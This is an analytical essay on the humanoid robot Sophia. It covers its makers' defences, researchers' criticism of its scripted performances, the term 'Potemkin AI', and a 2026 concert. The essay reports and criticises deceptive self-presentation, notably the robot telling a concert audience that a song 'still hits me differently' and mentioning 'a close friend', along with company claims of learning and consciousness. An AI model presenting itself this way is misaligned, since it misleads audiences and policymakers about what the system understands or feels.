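Goertzel's example of a good end was nursing. A patient with Covid might think a robot caring for them kinder and more understanding than it is, but he questioned whether that was really bad, since a patient with a fever would respond better to a warm face than to a metal one. He contrasted this with a human-looking robot that sold things door to door and used its looks to cheat people. The comparison is useful because it draws attention to who benefits from the illusion. The patient would benefit in the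 nursing example, but when Sophia appeared at a bank's conference for a five-figure fee, the company and the sponsor benefited. The medical robots were also still only being discussed. And the illusion could hurt even a patient, who might describe a new symptom to the robot, assume that it had understood, and not call a nurse.

The nursing example reflected a larger hope of Goertzel's. He thought the best way to make future AGI benevolent was to raise it like a child, by having it do caring work alongside people, and that lovable robots would give it the opportunity. For that to work, the robot has to learn from the people it meets. He conceded that the practical difficulty of getting Sophia to do anything had pushed these ambitions aside for a while. To reach AGI, he would have built a "robo toddler" that learned to talk about what it could see, so that its words were tied to experience.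 Sophia's fame was supposed to advance AGI, but it drew work away from that goal, because Sophia had to talk fluently about sport, the weather or whatever conference it was attending, and its programmers had to go back to handwritten rules.

### Sophia's chatbot against Facebook's

Shortly before the Fridman interview, Goertzel connected Sophia's chatbot to one that Facebook had released. Facebook's chatbot was based on a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. He left the two talking to each other on a server for some weeks, partly to collect training data.

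Goertzel reported that Facebook's program produced a wider variety of fluent sentences but "rambles like mad". Sophia's program repeated the same sentence structures more but could hold a line of conversation for much longer. He said neither really understood what was going on. He gave no scores and was not a neutral judge, though he criticized his own program too. The difference he described is what one would expect from how the two programs worked. Sophia's software was designed to give a conversation a beginning, a middle and an end, and its writers had supplied much of the material, while Facebook's program had to get from one sentence to the next without such help. Language models built on transformers can now hold long, coherent conversations on almost any subject, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day.

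### Fiction and "real science"

Hanson himself offered a different defence at an online meeting on 7 March 2018, seven weeks after LeCun's Facebook post. He told Riccio that Sophia was "simultaneously real and a work of aspirational fiction". He proposed to turn existing technology into a character that conveyed a speculative story about AI, and to decide what such a robot should represent in the future. He called this state between reason and imagination "dream truth".

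Riccio argues that art leads the development of social robots at this stage and technology follows, so anyone who judges Sophia by the standards of the best current AI "misses the point". He compares Sophia's audiences to theatregoers, who cannot know what a performer really feels and do not need to, as long as they are willing to suspend disbelief.

This is true of theatre audiences, who know they are suspending disbelief, but nobody told the UN delegates who had written Sophia's lines. Riccio's defence is also hard to reconcile with Goertzel's, because Goertzel wanted critics to recognise the AI in Sophia as real AI, while Riccio wanted them to stop judging it as AI.

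Hanson Robotics has tried to present Sophia as both fiction and science. On its page about the robot, the company describes Sophia as a "human-crafted science fiction character" and a platform for advanced research. Writing in the robot's voice, it says that Sophia is fiction in some ways and "real science" in others. The same description appears in *Sophia the Robot* (2023), a biography published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. In 2017, a company spokesperson similarly told Quartz that Sophia was not just the code or the hardware but a "holistic entity and concept", so a second identical robot would not have a separate identity. This treats Sophia as a character, which suits a company that says it has built 24 versions of the robot.

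Parts of the page are more candid than anything Hanson said on television. It says that no AI is nearly as smart as a human, "not even mine", and that people help to write many of Sophia's thoughts. A few lines earlier, however, it says that scientists tested the software with "the Tononi Phi measurement of consciousness" and found that Sophia may have a rudimentary form of it. Phi comes from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory that consciousness depends on how far the parts of a system act on one another as a single whole. The theory is controversial, and it gives little support to the claim about Sophia, because Tononi applies it to the physical machine and not to the program. He argues that ordinary digital computers have almost no consciousness, whatever software they run.

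Readers can't tell from the page whether the sentence about consciousness is science or fiction, which is the problem with describing Sophia as both. A novelist's disclaimer covers the whole book, but here readers have to sort the claims one at a time. The company can defend any claim as research if it holds up and as storytelling if it doesn't.

The company's FAQ, which has a 2023 copyright date, has the same problem. Hanson Robotics calls Sophia "first and foremost a research platform" and also an evolving fictional character. It says that Sophia learns from every mistake and knows which facial expression to use "without being programmed", which it takes as a sign that the robot can learn appropriate feelings. But writers had put many of the smiles and nods into the text by hand.

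## Where other researchers stood, 2017 to 2026

Fewer researchers shared LeCun's objection than the press coverage suggests. Several specialists had criticised Sophia before he did, but most of them objected to its Saudi citizenship. Most of the people who wrote about the robot after his tweet made different arguments from his.

### Critics of the citizenship

Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Bath, is the easiest to misclassify, because she used LeCun's word before he did. She said of Sophia's citizenship, "It's obviously bullshit," in The Verge's *Pretending to give a robot citizenship helps no one*, published on 30 October 2017, more than two months before his tweet. She objected to "a supposed equal you can turn on and off", and asked how it affects people to think they can buy a citizen. Her argument would apply equally to a far better robot, because even if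 Sophia had understood every word it heard, a company would still have owned it and could have switched it off.

Hussein Abbass, a professor who works on making autonomous systems trustworthy, published his objection the same day. In *An AI professor discusses concerns about granting citizenship to robot Sophia*, Abbass (2017) called citizenship one of the most honourable concepts for a human being. In the reprint, Robohub's *Three concerns about granting citizenship to robot Sophia* (2017), he described the grant as "a declaration of trust" in a technology that had not yet earned it. So better technology could in principle resolve his objection, unlike Bryson's.

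The law professor Ryan Calo wrote in April 2018, after LeCun's tweet, but he too discussed Sophia's citizenship rather than how well the robot worked. In Cato Unbound's *Much Ado about Robots* (2018), he advised readers to "note the ugly irony and move on". He admitted that the idea of robot rights had once tempted him, since the law already recognises rights in corporations, animals and ships. But he wanted law and policy that steer AI towards human flourishing, and thought "state-imposed animism" was the least helpful way to get them.

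*On Robots and Citizens* (2017), a blog post from the Delft Design for Values institute at Delft University of Technology, appeared the day after the Riyadh announcement and called it a publicity stunt. It also praised the robot's "very remarkable qualities", in particular its ability to understand and answer speech. Engineers sometimes say "understand" when they mean only that a machine turns speech into text and responds to it, and the post may have meant no more than that. Still, a sceptical post from a technical university credited Sophia with the understanding LeCun would deny. This is slight evidence, probably unintended, for his claim that the act was taking people in.

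Kriti Sharma, then vice president of AI at the accounting software company Sage, came closest of the critics to LeCun's later position. Her first-person commentary for Fortune also carries Bethany Cianciolo's name. On 27 October, Sharma and Cianciolo (2017) argued in *We're All Getting Played by Sophia the Robot* that giving AI a human platform leaves the public with "a false sense of what AI actually is". They also complained that such robots reinforce ideas about gender and that talk of a robot takeover frightens people away from useful software.

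Sharma went further than LeCun by writing that robots "should not pretend to be human at all", which would rule out Sophia even if its makers explained every script. LeCun was complaining that people were being fooled. Sharma also had a commercial interest, as the creator of Pegg, a virtual assistant for business accounts with users in 135 countries. Faceless software like Pegg was unlikely to get a magazine cover, so Goertzel's charge of jealousy would fit her a little better than it fits LeCun, but it would not answer her criticism any more than it answers his.

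### Partial defenders

Sophia's makers had put some of its code online, and Quartz reported in November 2017 that experts who had reviewed the code agreed that Sophia was "a chatbot with a face". Quartz did not name the experts or say how many there were. Their description hardly differs from Goertzel's own comparison with Siri, though it sounds like an insult. Quartz added that the software was not necessarily trivial.

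Andrew Spielberg, then a PhD student at MIT, told Quartz that Sophia's biggest contribution was probably "having many different human-like components working together". Others had built each component better. Disney's animatronic Abraham Lincoln, for example, had less jarring facial expressions, though it could not hold a conversation.

This supports Goertzel's claim that the achievement was the integration. But the benefit Spielberg mentioned was that legs, a face and the ability to answer questions can together be "more convincing" than any of them alone. A robot can become more convincing without becoming more intelligent, which was LeCun's worry. Neither Spielberg nor the code reviewers were responding to LeCun's tweet, which he posted two months later.

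Lex Fridman, an AI researcher and podcast host, discussed LeCun's criticism with Goertzel on the AI Podcast in 2020. He raised the critics' complaint that people like Goertzel sat back and let the world go on being captivated. He also remarked that people would credit Sophia with some intelligence even if it had nothing in its head and just sat there. Fridman was more indulgent than the critics, and seems to have regarded the public's fascination and LeCun's frustration as parts of the same "beautiful dance" of creating AI, which he called "almost essential".

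Fridman compared Sophia with Boston Dynamics' robots, which he admired. He said those robots are "very far from intelligent", yet people immediately treat them as if they were AGI. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and emeritus professor at MIT, has described the same habit without mentioning Sophia. MIT News quotes him as saying that when people see a robot perform well at one thing, it "fools us into thinking" that it has a human's general competence.

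Viewers therefore supply part of the illusion, and Hanson Robotics is not to blame for all of it. But a four-legged robot keeping its balance involves no claim to understand the meaning behind words. Fridman also did not explain why the illusion should be essential to progress, and most of the progress since then has come from language models, which do not have faces.

### Sharkey's warning and Bryson's conditions

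In November 2018 Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, argued in the Forbes article *Mama Mia It's Sophia* that the robot could do harm. He placed it in a long line of show robots and asked whether its critics were "just jealous buzz-kills". He answered that Sophia was appearing on international platforms in front of ministers when governments needed a realistic idea of what AI could do. Businesses and public bodies were starting to let AI make decisions about loans, job interviews, bail, prison sentences and medical care, and governments had to decide what to allow.

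LeCun had called the whole thing a scam. Sharkey was more careful about intent, writing that Sophia's creators "may have crossed a line" and that it was unclear how much they knew about the dangers.

The argument is plausible, but its last step needs evidence. A minister who thinks a robot understands speech might trust sentencing software too readily, or might spend time on robot citizenship that would be better spent on biased software. The Verge had raised the second possibility a year earlier, when it said that real problems such as biased sentencing algorithms made the hypothetical ones look like "indulgent sideshows". Showing that either happened would require an example of a decision that was worse because of Sophia. The robot's official honours are weak examples, because they look like governments seeking publicity, which governments can do without being mistaken about what the robot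 is. Sinapayen (2018), in *Sophia the Robot, More Marketing Machine Than AI Marvel*, reports another such honour, an electronic visa from Azerbaijan in October 2018.

Bryson wrote about Sophia again in the same month, this time objecting to how people presented the robot. The World AI Show in Mauritius had invited her to speak and then announced Sophia as if it were another human speaker. *Putting Sophia or Diella on stage, ethically* (Bryson, 2018) reprints her reply, in which she refused to take part if the organisers claimed that a robot was giving a keynote: "I cannot support this kind of fraud." She had sent similar emails before, sometimes turning down decent money.

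The organisers replied at length about the event's importance for Africa. Bryson answered that she did not see how a charade about who controls technology would help African farmers. She offered to come if the organisers made clear that the robot was reading a speech and said who had prepared it, and if one of the robot's programmers sat on the panel to answer the other panellists' questions.

The travel did not work out, but Bryson heard afterwards that the show had told its audience the keynote was completely scripted, which she called "excellent news". She was less pleased that it had also introduced Sophia as a Saudi citizen. According to her, the robot had received only honorary citizenship. She later appeared with Sophia at a banking event, where the organisers again admitted that Sophia was scripted.

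These conditions are a better answer to Goertzel and Hanson than anything LeCun wrote. They would be useful even if most of the audience preferred the illusion, because anyone who cared would know whose words they were hearing and have somebody to question. They also required little effort, and the Mauritius organisers met at least half of the first one within a fortnight.

Bryson agreed with LeCun about the deception but not about the label. Without naming him, she complained that too much of the discussion on Twitter was about robots being puppets, and wrote that "puppet" becomes "a worse and worse metaphor" as AI improves. The word was fair enough for Sophia in 2018, but a critic who relies on it has no argument left once the robot can compose its own replies, even though someone is still responsible for what it says.

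She applied the same test in late 2025 to Diella, an AI system that Albania calls its "Minister of State for AI". When she was invited to share a panel with it at an anti-corruption conference in Vienna, she told the organisers she would ask how it was built, how it logged its decisions and who was responsible for them. She pointed out that Sophia's hosts had at least admitted to scripting, while nobody, as far as she knew, had said who was programming Diella. On 9 December the organisers told her that Diella would not be on the panel.

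Academic philosophers have treated Sophia mainly as an example of deception. Müller (2021), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, mentions it as a problematic case in a section on robots that deceive. His broad definition of AI also bears on whether Sophia was AI at all. It covers any artificial computational system whose complex behaviour helps it reach goals, but he notes that some robots use no AI because they blindly follow a complete script. By that standard, Sophia's chatbot was a modest form of AI, but Sophia was close to a factory robot when it recited a script.

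### How much these voices can show

Nobody seems to have surveyed AI researchers about Sophia. *Threat or Trailblazer*, a student thesis at Utrecht University, analysed 111 news articles about the robot, so it provides some evidence about journalists but none about what researchers thought. In a January 2018 article that Techyes copies, The Verge reported that researchers were angry but named only LeCun among them.

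That leaves about ten people, and journalists chose several of them. A reporter writing about hype will call someone likely to complain about it, and researchers who found Sophia harmless had little reason to write an article saying so. The best sign that the critics were more than a small, vocal group comes from Riccio, who wrote for the robot and calls the project more art than industry. He concedes that many scientists do not take its abilities seriously. He does not say how many, though, and not taking a robot seriously is a much milder reaction than LeCun's.

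### "Potemkin AI" after LeCun

The phrase "Potemkin AI" remained in use after the quarrel, but with a different meaning. In August 2018, seven months after the tweet, the technology scholar Jathan Sadowski published an essay titled *Potemkin AI* in Real Life. It mentions neither LeCun nor Sophia, and Sadowski introduces the term with "We can call this", the way a writer introduces a term of his own. He may have seen the tweet, but people had long called all sorts of shams "Potemkin", and he and LeCun could easily have applied the word to AI separately.

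Sadowski uses "Potemkin AI" to mean services that claim to run on software while people do the work out of sight. His model is the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing machine of 1770 with a human player hidden in the cabinet. His modern examples include SpinVox, a company accused of using people to transcribe voicemails that its software was supposed to convert, and police surveillance in China, where teams of people were still sorting photographs by hand. This meaning is much closer to what LeCun called "Wizard-of-Oz AI". Sadowski also lists a product of LeCun's own employer, Facebook, whose personal assistant M relied on humans until the company closed it in 2018.

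Sophia fits this meaning only loosely, because its writers usually prepared its lines before a performance. Another of Sadowski's examples is a closer match. In the 1730s the French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson exhibited a mechanical duck that seemed to eat, digest and excrete. The food went into one container, and the droppings came from another that had been filled beforehand. Sophia's chatbot did more with its input than the duck did, but most of its replies had also been loaded in advance.

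Later writers took the phrase from Sadowski, or at least used it in his sense. Real Life's *Plausible Disavowal* credits him with it and mentions it alongside "fauxtomation", the writer Astra Taylor's word for much the same thing. According to a review in boundary 2 online, the scholar Kate Crawford applies it to systems that work only because of hidden human labour. *Potemkin AI* (2021), an episode of the podcast This Machine Kills, calls it "a critical concept", though Sadowski co-hosts the podcast. These later writers and speakers use the phrase to criticise companies for keeping badly paid workers out of sight.

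### Sophia in 2026

LeCun left Meta, Facebook's parent company, in 2025, and he seems to have said nothing more about Sophia in public. The robot still performs. Riccio describes it singing a Björk song to more than 60,000 people at a Hong Kong festival, with its lips slightly out of sync. It later made its classical debut with the Hong Kong Baptist University Symphony Orchestra, on 29 April 2026.

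Hong Kong Baptist University's *HKBU Symphony Orchestra utilises AI and art tech to redefine live music* (2026) bills Sophia as an "embodied humanoid soloist". Sophia sang three original songs, with orchestral parts written by a team at the university. The conductor, Johnny Poon, told Ho (2026), who covered the concert for the South China Morning Post, that he had come across Sophia in one of the newspaper's videos and seen that it "could conduct intelligent conversation". That would have been a mistake in 2017, but not necessarily in 2026, because a company can now connect a robot to a language model.

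Sophia's statements to the audience about itself are harder to defend. Between songs it said that it had written the lyrics with its music coach, Jovanka von Wilsdorf, and other musicians, which at least told people that humans were involved. But it also said that one song "still hits me differently", and that they had written it when "a close friend of ours" was feeling very low. A better language model would not make either statement true. Mishra (2026), in *Robot sings with live orchestra in AI-themed concert in Hong Kong*, quotes a more careful line, in which Sophia says that it does not experience emotions "the same way humans do" and wants to "simulate that connection". Even this leaves open the possibility that it experiences them in some other way.

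Hong Kong's Secretary for Culture, Sports and Tourism was in the audience at the gala concert. Sharkey had worried about ministers watching Sophia, but a minister is less likely to form a view of AI policy at a concert than at the United Nations.
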